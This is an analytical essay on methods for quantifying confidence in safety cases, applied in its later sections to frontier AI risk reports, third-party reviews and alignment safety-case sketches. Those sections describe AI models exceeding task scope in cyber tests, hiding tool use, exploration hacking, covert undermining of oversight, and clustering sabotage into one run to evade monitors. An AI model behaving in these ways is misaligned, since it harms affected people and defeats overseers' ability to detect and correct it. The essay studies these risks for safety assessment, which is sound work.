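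Graydon and Holloway reproduced ten of the examples at least partly, and found counterexamples for nine methods. They found none for the other three because they had no suitable example to vary. Neither Guo nor Guiochet and colleagues had published a complete worked example. Hobbs and Lloyd had published the numbers for only part of theirs. Graydon and Holloway reproduced that part, but couldn't tell what some of its statements meant. For example, one statement was that information for developing applications is available, and the table gave this a probability of 60% even if the safety manual didn't define the scope of the product.

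A counterexample proves that a method can fail, but not that it often does. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might give odd results in extreme cases and good ones in typical cases, but they think its proposers would have to show this, and that worked examples can't.

### One weak premise among many strong ones

Ayoub and colleagues' method averages belief over hazards. Their example claims that engineers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every identified hazard. Graydon and Holloway raised the number of hazards from two to 21. Belief was 0.8 for twenty of the hazards and 0.815 for the last, which gives 0.801 for the claim. They then supposed that somebody had entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover for one hazard, so that its proof was worthless. Belief for that hazard falls to 0.05, and the average becomes

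$$\frac{19 \times 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815}{21} = 0.765 .$$

Ayoub and colleagues set no exact threshold for accepting an argument, but they rejected one because its uncertainty was very high relative to belief. This argument's uncertainty is below 0.1, so it would pass despite having no real evidence about one of its hazards.

Cyra and Górski's method has the opposite problem, because one of its rules works much like multiplication. Suppose assessors are certain that engineers have dealt with four hazards out of twenty, have very high confidence about thirteen, and high confidence about three. The method gives "very low" confidence that the system is safe. It gives the same result if they are certain about nineteen hazards and have almost no evidence about the twentieth, so a regulator who sees only the result can't tell the two systems apart.

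Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the yes-or-no check on each premise comes first, so Assurance 2.0 would never reach the calculation in the first example. This is a good answer to that example and to one of the reviewers' main worries, that a high overall number might give engineers an excuse not to investigate a failed test.

The answer is weaker when the premises are less extreme. Suppose the claim is that all of twenty hazards are under control, with one subclaim for each:

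| Confidence in the 20 subclaims | Average | All true, if independent | Highest possible confidence that all are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 at 95%, one at 5% | 90.5% | 1.9% | 5% |
| 19 at 95%, one at 70% | 93.8% | 26% | 70% |
| All at 95% | 95% | 36% | 95% |
| All at 99.75% | 99.75% | 95.1% | 99.75% |

The yes-or-no check catches the first row. Whether it catches the second depends on whether the assessors call a claim true at 70% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how much confidence is enough. The 80% subclaim in their hazard example evidently passes, and they also apply their formula to an AI incident procedure in which one step has only 48% confidence. Their official standard is indefeasibility, but an assessor who thought a claim indefeasible would almost certainly be more than 80% confident in it.

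An assessor might well accept each premise in the third row, and the top claim would then follow logically, yet the chance that all twenty premises are true may be only 36%. To guarantee 95% confidence in the top claim, however the premises depend on each other, the doubts about them can add up to at most 5%. Twenty equally strong premises would therefore need 99.75% confidence each, while five would need only 99%. An assessor who looks at one premise at a time can't tell how much confidence to require of it.

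The check therefore moves the hard judgement to the decision about what counts as true. It is still worth having because it makes somebody look at every premise. But its protection depends on how strictly assessors apply it, and Bloomfield and Rushby report no trial in which different assessors judged the same premises.

They also suggest that the calculation can draw attention to premises that assessors accepted with some hesitation. An average does this poorly, because replacing one 95% with 70% lowers the average by just over one percentage point but lowers the product by more than a quarter. Sorting the premises by confidence would also reveal the weak one, without any formula.

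### Splitting one premise into ten

The number of hazards in an argument is partly a matter of taste, since engineers can describe the same dangerous states as one hazard or as several. Bloomfield and Rushby restate the resulting objection with simple numbers. Two subclaims have confidence of 95% and 50%, and their average is 72.5%. If someone splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each also at 95%, the average becomes

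$$\frac{10 \times 95\% + 50\%}{11} = 90.9\% .$$

The system and the evidence are the same as before.

Graydon and Holloway showed that the way hazards are counted can change the result. In Yamamoto's method, which scores claims from −2 to 2, merging nine well-controlled hazards into one lowered the score for safety from 1.85 to 1.25. In Ayoub and colleagues' method, merging hazards seems to lower belief from 0.765 to 0.555, with uncertainty of about 0.07, which leaves the argument acceptable. Graydon and Holloway reported a belief of 0.079, which would make it unacceptable, but they appear to have divided by 21 when only three hazards were left.

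Bloomfield and Rushby call the objection contrived. They say that arguments of this kind divide naturally into parts, and that where there is a choice about how to divide them, confidence in the parts will adjust. For example, if engineers split a test campaign into ten smaller ones, each deserves less confidence than the whole.

That is true of test campaigns but not of hazards. Ten small campaigns provide ten pieces of evidence for one claim, whereas splitting a claim about hazards produces ten narrower claims. If assessors are 95% confident that engineers have controlled all ten hazards, they must be at least 95% confident about each one, because the claim about the group implies the claim about each hazard. Confidence in the parts therefore can't fall below 95%, but it would have to fall to about 75% to keep the average at 72.5%.

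A better reply is available from their own formula, which gives each subclaim a weight equal to its share of the risk. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, its ten parts together still cover half:

$$10 \times 0.05 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 50\% = 72.5\% .$$

With weights like these, the way people count hazards makes no difference. But somebody has to estimate the shares, which a plain average doesn't require. Graydon and Holloway found that wherever the proposers supplied weights for an argument over hazards, the weights were equal, and that the papers gave no other advice on choosing them.

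### A hazard list that hardly matters

Zhao and colleagues proposed a standard network pattern for each step of an argument. In their example, assessors are 90% confident that engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, and 85% confident that the hazard list is complete. The network gives 89.46% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway changed only the figure for the hazard list:

| Confidence that the hazard list is complete | Confidence that the system is safe |
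|---|---|
| 99.9% | 89.996% |
| 85% | 89.460% |
| 0.1% | 86.404% |

(Bloomfield and Rushby mistakenly give the last input as 0.01%.) Someone who is almost certain that the list omits hazards should not be 86% confident that the system is safe.

The cause is a single probability table. In that table, an incomplete list spoils the argument only if information about the missing hazards is obtainable, and then only 20% of the time. The published results correspond to a 20% chance that the information is obtainable, so with an almost certainly incomplete list the calculation is

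$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.999 \times 0.2 \times 0.2) \approx 0.864 .$$

An incomplete list can therefore do damage at most 4% of the time. The reviewers' table of inputs has 85% where the results require 20%. Using 85% would lower confidence in safety to about 75%, which is still high. Zhao and colleagues had themselves called the table "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to discuss it.

Bloomfield and Rushby again answer that such a poor side-claim would fail the logical check. They also multiply by confidence in the side-claim, which gives 76.5% for the original example and 89.9% for the optimistic one. With 0.1% confidence in the list, the result would be 0.09%. That is reasonable as a guaranteed minimum but too pessimistic as a best estimate, because a system with an unlisted hazard may still be safe.

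Their third answer is that standard patterns don't suit networks, and that people should build each network by hand for its argument. This would help with dependencies that a pattern leaves out, but not much with a bad table, since people also fill in the tables of a handmade network. Bloomfield and Rushby built their own testing network by hand, and its reported results don't match its printed tables.

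A person can also choose a bad structure, with or without a standard pattern. For instance, a network in the manual of a European project called SERENE derives safety from one node for how often failures occur and another for how severe they are. Graydon and Holloway invented two systems with the same four failure rates and the same four severities. In one system the most frequent failures are the mildest, and in the other they are the worst. Expected harm is about a million times greater in the second, but the network represents both systems identically because it doesn't record which rate belongs to which severity.

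Setting an important input to its extremes would have exposed the fault in Zhao's network within minutes. Graydon and Holloway recommend trying their extreme cases on any new method, and the advice also applies to a network built for a single argument.

### Two attempts at direct evidence

Only two of the twelve methods came with data from people. Cyra and Górski recruited 31 master's students in information technology and gave them a two-hour lecture on the kind of argument involved. They divided the students into three groups, each assigned a different type of argument step. Each student received five simple arguments with the premises already rated, and rated each conclusion. A rating consisted of a decision, on a four-level scale from "acceptable" to "rejectable", and confidence in that decision, on a six-level scale from none to "for sure".

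The researchers measured consistency by asking students to rate the same conclusion again. They measured accuracy by comparing the students' ratings with the output of the formulas. Both figures are root-mean-square differences, in which large disagreements count for more than small ones:

| | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency: a student's first and second ratings | 0.62 of a level | 1.03 levels |
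| Accuracy: a student's rating and the formula | 0.66 of a level | 1.10 levels |

The formulas thus disagreed with the students about as much as the students disagreed with themselves. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging, but they point out that Cyra and Górski tuned and tested the formulas on the same data and didn't mention any safeguard against overfitting. Formulas tuned to fifteen classroom arguments may do worse on new ones. Experienced engineers may also reason differently from students.

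The larger problem is that the experiment measures "accuracy" by comparing a formula with people's opinions, so a formula that reproduced a common mistake would score well. The students' inconsistency is still a useful finding. They made errors of roughly one level, the difference between "acceptable" and "tolerable", on short arguments with the premises already rated. In a real case, assessors also have to rate the premises.

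Nair and colleagues surveyed 21 safety experts, whom they had chosen personally or recruited through LinkedIn. After watching a presentation of the method, the experts said whether it would lead to more accurate assessments of safety evidence. Four strongly agreed, nine agreed and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. People tend to respond favourably when researchers present their own method, and the papers describe no attempt to hide which answer the researchers hoped for. The experts also had no results from which to judge accuracy.

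Graydon and Holloway found a flaw in this method that is easy to miss when the method is presented. To judge whether a hazard log is trustworthy, the assessor answers four questions, including whether different people wrote and checked it and whether there is information on their competence. Suppose two engineers have a long record of incompetence, but they work independently, attend all the workshops, and have a manager who documents everything. The assessor can truthfully answer "absolutely" to every question, because a record of incompetence is information on competence. The method then gives very high confidence in their hazard log.

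### What practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, researchers at the University of Victoria interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees averaged 16 years of experience in assurance, in industries such as cars, aviation, defence and rail.

| Way of assessing confidence | Practitioners who had used it (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
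| Defeaters | 12 |
| Checklists | 9 |
| Quantitative methods, on a real system | 2 |

Another 13 people knew about quantitative methods but had never applied them to a real system. Thirteen people expressed negative opinions, and only one expressed a positive opinion.

One reason for the negative opinions was that nobody knows whether the methods work. Some said that a baseless number is worse than none, because managers trust numbers from engineers and may stop looking for other evidence. One practitioner imagined telling a regulator that the company was 86% confident its system wouldn't harm anyone, and then having to defend the mathematics behind that figure. Others doubted that experts could turn what they know about a process into a reliable number.

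About half also had trouble interpreting the result. Graydon and Holloway found hardly anything in the twelve proposals about how to use the number to make a decision, so a reader can't tell whether a result of 80% is far too low to deploy the system or more than enough.

The work involved also discourages people from using these methods. One recent method based on belief functions needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, so an argument with 500 nodes would need between 1,500 and 2,000.

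These interviews explain why few people use the methods, but they are weak evidence that the methods give wrong answers. At least 12 of the 13 critics had never tried one on a real system, much like Nair's experts. The researchers also interviewed only 19 people, recruited through their own professional contacts, so the sample can't represent the whole profession.

Seventeen of the practitioners said that assessing confidence had helped a project, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or at least recommended. Only six had used the results to support a decision to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers, customers and other stakeholders.

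Their preferred alternative has its own problems. One practitioner thought that people rely too much on peer review, and several didn't know when to stop looking for defeaters. One could therefore argue that an untested calculation is no worse than an untested review, but Graydon and Holloway answer that if people know equally little about both, the calculation is riskier because readers are likely to trust it more. That seems right for a single number sent to a regulator, but less convincing when engineers use their own estimates to find weak spots in their assurance argument.

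### What a convincing test would look like

Graydon and Holloway suggest three kinds of study. The first would check whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results. Such agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since a method that always produced "medium" would pass. The second would have several teams write arguments for the same system and check whether the method produces similar ratings for all of them. The third would compare calculated confidence with later accidents and incidents.

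The two reviewers wrote this in 2016. Eight years later, the researchers who interviewed practitioners were still asking for controlled experiments and large case studies. Bloomfield and Rushby's December 2025 report includes no trial of their new method. The user studies it mentions cover opinions and experience, and it cites no comparison of calculated confidence with how often the claims turned out to be true, though one may exist. Bloomfield and Rushby claim that their method withstands the NASA counterexamples, but even if they are right about every one, this would show only that the method avoids some known mistakes.

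The third kind of study is the most informative, but it is also the hardest to do because accidents are rare and companies keep their safety cases confidential. Researchers could start with smaller claims that can be checked within months, for example that integration testing will find no further critical fault in a module. Suppose a method gives 95% confidence to each of many such claims, but only 90% of them are true. If the claims are independent, about 150 of them would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A large engineering company probably checks that many claims in a year.

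## What happened when the methods were applied to AI safety cases

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the claim that a frontier AI model does not give cyberattackers unacceptable help. They started from a safety case template published by Goemans and colleagues in 2024 and made up the missing details and probabilities. Their numbers therefore don't describe a real model, but the exercise still tests how the calculation works on an argument about AI.

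### A seven-day limit for new kinds of attack

The top claim is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its two subclaims are that the model would not make attackers noticeably better at conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. This is an inability argument, because it relies on what the model can't do. In a control argument, the developer instead accepts that the model could do harm and relies on safeguards to prevent that harm.

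Developers can test whether a model helps with known attacks, but nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. The template therefore relies on monitoring after deployment. In the version by Barrett and colleagues, the developer needs at most seven days to detect a novel attack and take the model offline. This has three subclaims:

- **Detection:** incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.
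- **Revision:** the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting such an attack.
- **Removal:** the developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

One side-claim is that the three activities follow one another without delay. Each subclaim also has its own evidence and side-claim. For the subclaim about removal, the evidence is a successful drill of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the drill resembled real conditions.

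Another part of the argument limits the damage during the seven days. The assumption is that no past novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of losses in the week after its detection, so an AI-enabled one won't either. But the developer's seven days begin with the attack, while the historical week begins with its detection. An attack that does most of its damage before it is detected could therefore cause more than $1 billion of losses within the seven days, even if its losses in the week after detection stayed below that amount.

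### From seven components to one number

The three subclaims get their confidence from these invented inputs:

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

By the product rule, the three subclaims together have a confidence of

$$0.48 \times 0.81 \times 0.56 \approx 0.218 .$$

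Multiplying by 0.8 for the side-claim about delays leaves 0.17. Bloomfield and Rushby get about 0.22 because they leave that side-claim out. The sum of doubts gives zero with or without the side-claim, because the doubts about the three subclaims (0.52, 0.19 and 0.44) already add up to 1.15. A zero means that the rule guarantees no minimum level of confidence, and the claim may still be true.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how strong the seven components (three pieces of evidence and four side-claims) would have to be for 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven have the same confidence $p$, the two rules give

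$$7p - 6 = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.9929, \qquad p^7 = 0.95 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 0.9927 .$$

Each component therefore needs about 99.3%. An argument with 70 necessary components would need about 99.93% for each. It is hard to imagine what evidence could justify such a figure for the removal subclaim, which is partly a forecast of whether executives will switch off a product that earns money.

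A second line of support for one subclaim adds little confidence in the overall claim. Barrett and colleagues mention that attacks could be detected by watching chat groups on the dark web or by sharing reports between companies' security centres. If each method had a 60% chance of success and they were independent, the chance of detection would rise from 60% to 84%. Confidence in the seven-day claim would rise only from 17% to 24%, because it also depends on the other components.

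Barrett's team suspected that the low result came partly from assuming independence, since the same staff and budget may serve all three activities. Bloomfield and Rushby revisited the example in December 2025 and concluded that the product is exact here. The revision deadline runs from detection, and the removal deadline runs from the moment the top claim becomes false, so the three figures are already conditional, as the chain rule requires. Shared staff can change the figures, but multiplying them is still correct.

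The 22% is the exact probability that all three activities meet their own deadlines, but the developer can finish within seven days without meeting all three. If detection takes two days, revision three and removal one, the developer has missed a deadline but finished in six days. The 22% is therefore the minimum probability of finishing within a week, assuming no delays between the activities. For a better estimate, assessors would have to say how long each activity might take, rather than only whether it meets its deadline.

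### Asking fifty copies of a language model

In a real case, someone has to supply the probabilities. The Delphi method is an established way to do this. Experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues lacked the access and time to consult human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and gave them 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or futurist. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points, or after the fifth round. The final estimate is an average that gives more weight to copies whose answers varied least between rounds.

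To validate the procedure, the researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All had known answers, and users had posted them after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and was better calibrated on these questions, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is a respectable result because the human forecasters could draw on more than six months of news from after the training data ended.

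A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 answers were "yes", someone who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone tell which answers were "yes". The panel's answers varied more on questions it got wrong, which hints that its disagreement is informative, but this result fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.053). The questions also came from a general forecasting site, so the test is weak evidence of how well the panel judges flaws in a safety case.

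The researchers then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters in the template would turn out to be right. They repeated the whole procedure ten times:

| Defeater | Mean estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
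| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
| Developers have incentives not to shut down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 |
| Developers see little of how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

If the first estimate is right, the chance that all eight defeaters are wrong is at most 27%, however they depend on one another, and about 0.03% if they are independent. Barrett and colleagues expect that further work on the case would eliminate or mitigate most of the defeaters.

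The small standard deviations mean that anyone who repeats the procedure should get similar answers. This is an advantage over asking a few colleagues, whose estimates an outsider can't reproduce. But the answers could all be wrong by 30 points and still agree. The 50 copies have the same training and therefore the same blind spots, whatever roles they play. The procedure also pushes them towards agreement by showing them each other's answers and giving more weight to copies that resist changing theirs.

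Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%. These defeaters may be about equally likely, or the panel may rate any plausible-sounding worry as fairly likely. Researchers could check by giving the panel defeaters from old safety cases, including some that investigators had confirmed and some they had refuted. A newer model might well do better than GPT-4o-mini, but it would need the same test. Barrett's team expects developers to use human experts for now, with or without help from models.

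### Which defeater to investigate first

Assurance 2.0 requires developers to deal with every defeater before deployment. The order still matters, because one confirmed defeater may force a redesign that makes other investigations pointless. Barrett and colleagues would start with defeaters that challenge the logic of the argument, and continue with those that would require the largest changes if confirmed. They rank the rest by the score

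$$\frac{w_P P + w_I I}{w_E E},$$

where $P$ is the probability that investigation will confirm the defeater, $I$ is the rise in confidence in the top claim if investigation refutes it, and $E$ is the effort on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer chooses the weights $w$.

They apply this to two defeaters, measuring $I$ on the seven-day claim. One is that attackers have kept novel attacks hidden for many weeks, which counts against detection within a day. Refuting it would raise confidence in detection from 0.6 to 0.85 and in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%. The other is that managers under pressure to keep the system online don't follow the shutdown protocol. Refuting that would raise the seven-day claim only to 20%. With all weights equal to 1, the scores are

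$$\frac{0.75 + 0.08}{0.6} = 1.38 \quad\text{(hidden attacks)}, \qquad \frac{0.65 + 0.03}{0.8} = 0.85 \quad\text{(shutdown protocol)} .$$

Ranking the hidden attacks first seems sensible, but $I$ hardly affects the result. A defeater that made no difference to confidence would score 1.5 and rank first if it had a 90% chance of confirmation and took the same effort as the hidden attacks. The researchers note that $P$ is about ten times larger than $I$ in their example, and advise developers to test how much the weights matter.

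Dividing $P$ by $E$ alone has a better justification. Suppose the two defeaters are independent, and confirming either one would send the developers back to redesign the system. Starting with the hidden attacks takes an expected effort of 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.80, because there is a 25% chance of needing the second investigation. Starting with the shutdown protocol takes 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.6 = 1.01. Developers could use $I$ beforehand to decide which defeaters are serious enough to put on the list.

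### Doubts about attacks that nobody can describe

The defeater about hidden attacks also exposed a gap in the method. Barrett and colleagues think investigation would quite likely confirm the defeater, and under Assurance 2.0 a case fails if it has a significant doubt that nobody can mitigate. To see what would happen next, they assumed that only a minor doubt remains, namely that monitoring will find every novel attack but will sometimes take more than one day.

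Developers have to estimate the risk of even a minor doubt before they can accept it. Here, that means estimating the likelihood and damage of an unknown kind of attack that is detected late. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can assess unknown attacks in advance, but developers need such an assessment to justify the monitoring. The researchers expect the same difficulty with other harms from frontier AI, because developers will often respond to unforeseeable dangers by promising to monitor for them.

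They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, so that society can absorb even an attack that nobody foresaw. This could solve part of the problem, because a developer who can't estimate the likelihood of an attack could assume that one will happen and argue only that the damage would be limited, for example because hospitals have backups that no attacker can reach. But such an argument needs a limit on the damage that holds for any method of attack, and a company that builds AI models controls few of the relevant safeguards.

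### "Very low but not negligible"

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could help bring about a catastrophe through their own actions. In its October 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4, it put this risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". It used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in an early 2026 report, and in July 2026 it assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as "very low".

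Anthropic then raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm to "low rather than very low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. This was a sound reason to raise it. By the pessimistic bound $x + y - xy$, if the claimed risk $y$ stays at 0.1% and the doubt $x$ rises from 1% to 5%, the guaranteed limit on the risk rises from 1.1% to 5.1%. But readers can't tell from the wording whether Anthropic meant a change that large or a much smaller one. Barrett's team wants developers to define an unacceptable risk as more than a stated probability of more than a stated loss, and Anthropic's rating of "low" doesn't specify a probability or a loss.

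Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a more explicit structure. The section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend, has eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe misalignment across a wide range of situations is "very unlikely". It has four lines of support:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
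- Experience with models that Anthropic deliberately trained to misbehave suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of the current models produced it.
- It is "unlikely" given the results of the alignment assessment.

The conclusion is stronger than any of the four lines. This is legitimate if the lines are reasonably independent, as with testing and static analysis of software. Suppose a reader starts from even odds for each line and takes "unlikely" to mean a 20% probability of misalignment and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 35%. Four independent lines would reduce the probability to about 2%, which fits "very unlikely". If the lines overlapped completely, the probability would be 20%.

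The lines of argument about earlier models and about the alignment assessment both assume that Anthropic can notice misalignment. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight in secret. If Claim 1 is false, both lines become much weaker. In a belief network, Claim 1 would be a common parent of the two, and the assessors would have to estimate how likely a clean record is if models can hide what they do.

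Anthropic also lists four limitations, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may be aware of being tested more often, than the company believes. Publishing these is useful, and an assessor could enter them in the argument as defeaters almost word for word. Assurance 2.0 would then require the company to refute each one or show that the risk it poses is below a stated threshold, and a limitation that could make Claim 1 false is hard to treat as minor.

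### Reviewers who accept the claim but not the argument

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these reports. This resembles Barrett and colleagues' recommendation that outsiders search for flaws, because developers tend to reason towards the answer they want. The reviewers usually agree with the overall grade and then list their doubts. In October 2025, METR (2025) objected that Claude Opus 4 might be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the evaluations wouldn't make obvious. The reviewers said this "slightly reduced" their confidence, but didn't say by how much.

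METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. The main disagreement concerned the alignment assessment, whose results may mean less if the model can tell that it is being tested. In Bayesian terms, the strength of this evidence depends on how often a misaligned model would pass. If an aligned model always passes, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 when a misaligned model passes 90% of the time, but 10 when it passes 10% of the time. The reviewers also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which is some evidence against the 10% figure.

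They added that they would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Under conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor who starts 90% confident that there are no critical faults gains less than three percentage points of confidence from such a record when predicting a period ten times as long. Even that gain assumes that future use resembles past use, which would not hold for a model that waits for a rare opportunity.

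In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on risks from automated research and development in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably disagree that the risk was very low if it had to rely only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including the results of its own evaluations. METR thus had confidence in the claim but little confidence in the argument for it, a distinction that writers on assurance often blur. Under Assurance 2.0 the developer would have to add the new evidence and reassess the argument, so that the next reviewer could see what evidence supports the conclusion.

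The reviews also differ in how much access the reviewers had. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. A few weeks later, METR had much wider access for its work on AI-automated research, published as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader might take "plausible" to mean 20% or 60%, which matters for a threshold meant to give early warning.

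Outsiders can't work out a figure themselves either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. If each organisation had published probability ranges for the threshold claim and its main premises, readers could have seen how far the two disagreed, probably without any of the redacted evidence being revealed.

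## Comparing the premises of alignment approaches

Developers have at least two ways to defend the claim that a model won't sabotage their work. They can argue from how they trained it, or from what they found when they tested it and examined its internals. The two arguments have different premises, and assessors deciding which one deserves more confidence also need to know how the premises within each argument depend on one another.

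### A case that rests on debate training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent is slightly better at the work than the people who oversee it, so they might not notice if it faked data or put false claims into a paper. The developer accepts that the agent could do this, and argues that training has made it honest enough.

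The training method is debate, in which two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right and a judge's choice of winner determines their rewards. One debater breaks the answer into subclaims, and the other assigns each subclaim a probability. They then follow a single line of argument down to a question small enough for a human, or a model that imitates human judges, to settle. There are too many possible arguments and counterarguments to follow them all. But strong debaters anticipate how each line would go, so the result of one line is evidence of who would have won the complete debate, much as a single game of Go is evidence of who plays better.

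After training, the agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, which would replace one to two weeks of human labour. It sends out a research paper, and staff reset the datacentre. The agent's answers and actions also go through debate, and the company keeps retraining it on the results. The argument needs four premises:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its policy.
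2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a small fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$, because training continues.
4. An agent with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues number about a dozen defeaters and discuss several other doubts. There is at least one of each kind:

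- **Rebutting:** the agent may never try some strategies that would earn high rewards, such as certain good counterarguments. Training can't reinforce what the agent never tries, so it would stop short of the equilibrium and premise 1 would be false. Researchers call this exploration hacking.
- **Undercutting:** evidence for premise 2 could come from trial debates in mathematics, where researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. The judges may do well there and still judge badly on research questions whose answers nobody can check.
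- **Undermining:** evidence for premise 4 includes a calculation of how many bad actions the agent could take before the next reset. If staff don't follow the deployment protocol, the calculation starts from false inputs.

Another weakness of the calculation behind premise 4 is that it doesn't account for how bad actions are distributed across runs. Its inputs are the error rate, the number of actions in a run and the number of bad actions that successful sabotage would require. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad ones. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is below one in a million. But an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs out of 100 and badly throughout the other also has a 1% error rate, and it can commit sabotage in one run in 100. In the worst case, one run in every three contains exactly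 30 bad actions and the other two contain none.

Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does the worst possible harm, but that doesn't determine how errors cluster. They worry mainly here about an agent that misbehaves only where the judges can't catch it, and such an agent would have strong reason to concentrate its errors in one run.

### A case that rests on tests and audits

Other developers rely on examining the finished model. In behavioural evaluations, they put it in situations where it could misbehave and record what it does. In interpretability audits, they examine its internal activity for signs of aims that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Each line of evidence supports the conclusion separately, so the argument may still hold if one of them fails.

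Safety engineers would probably prefer the debate case in one respect, because its argument determines how the company trains, isolates and resets the agent. That is closer to what Feakins and colleagues want from a safety case.

Some recent behavioural results are encouraging. Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date, based on its automated behavioural audit.

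The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access enabled and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

A result can also depend on how the testers word the task. Hoang (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra plays chess to show its "ability". Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this in its final output. When Hoang's prompt defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. The missing disclosure is worrying however the instruction is read, but some of the apparent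 cheating may have been a reasonable interpretation of a vague instruction.

Anthropic's interpretability audits build on its behavioural ones, as cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of the behavioural audit. A judge then scores, from 1 to 10, how strongly the internal readouts connect a given state to the model's behaviour. This review can reveal reasons for the behaviour that the behaviour alone would not. But both audits rely on the same transcripts, so both provide weaker support if those transcripts are unrepresentative of real use.

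### How dependence can reverse the ranking

Suppose the debate case and the testing case both support the claim that the agent won't sabotage research. Assessors have 90% confidence in each of the four debate premises. They also think that the tests and the audits would each justify 70% confidence if they were the only evidence. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on a question that the assessors haven't yet answered:

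| | Independent | Fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Debate case: four premises at 90%, all needed | 0.9⁴ = 65.6% | 90% |
| Testing case: two lines of support at 70% | 1 − 0.3² = 91% | 70% |

Confidence is much higher in the testing case under independence, but much higher in the debate case under full dependence. Dependence raises confidence in the debate case, which fails if any premise fails, and lowers it in the testing case, which fails only if both lines fail. The audits may therefore add as little as the second leg in Littlewood and Wright's software example.

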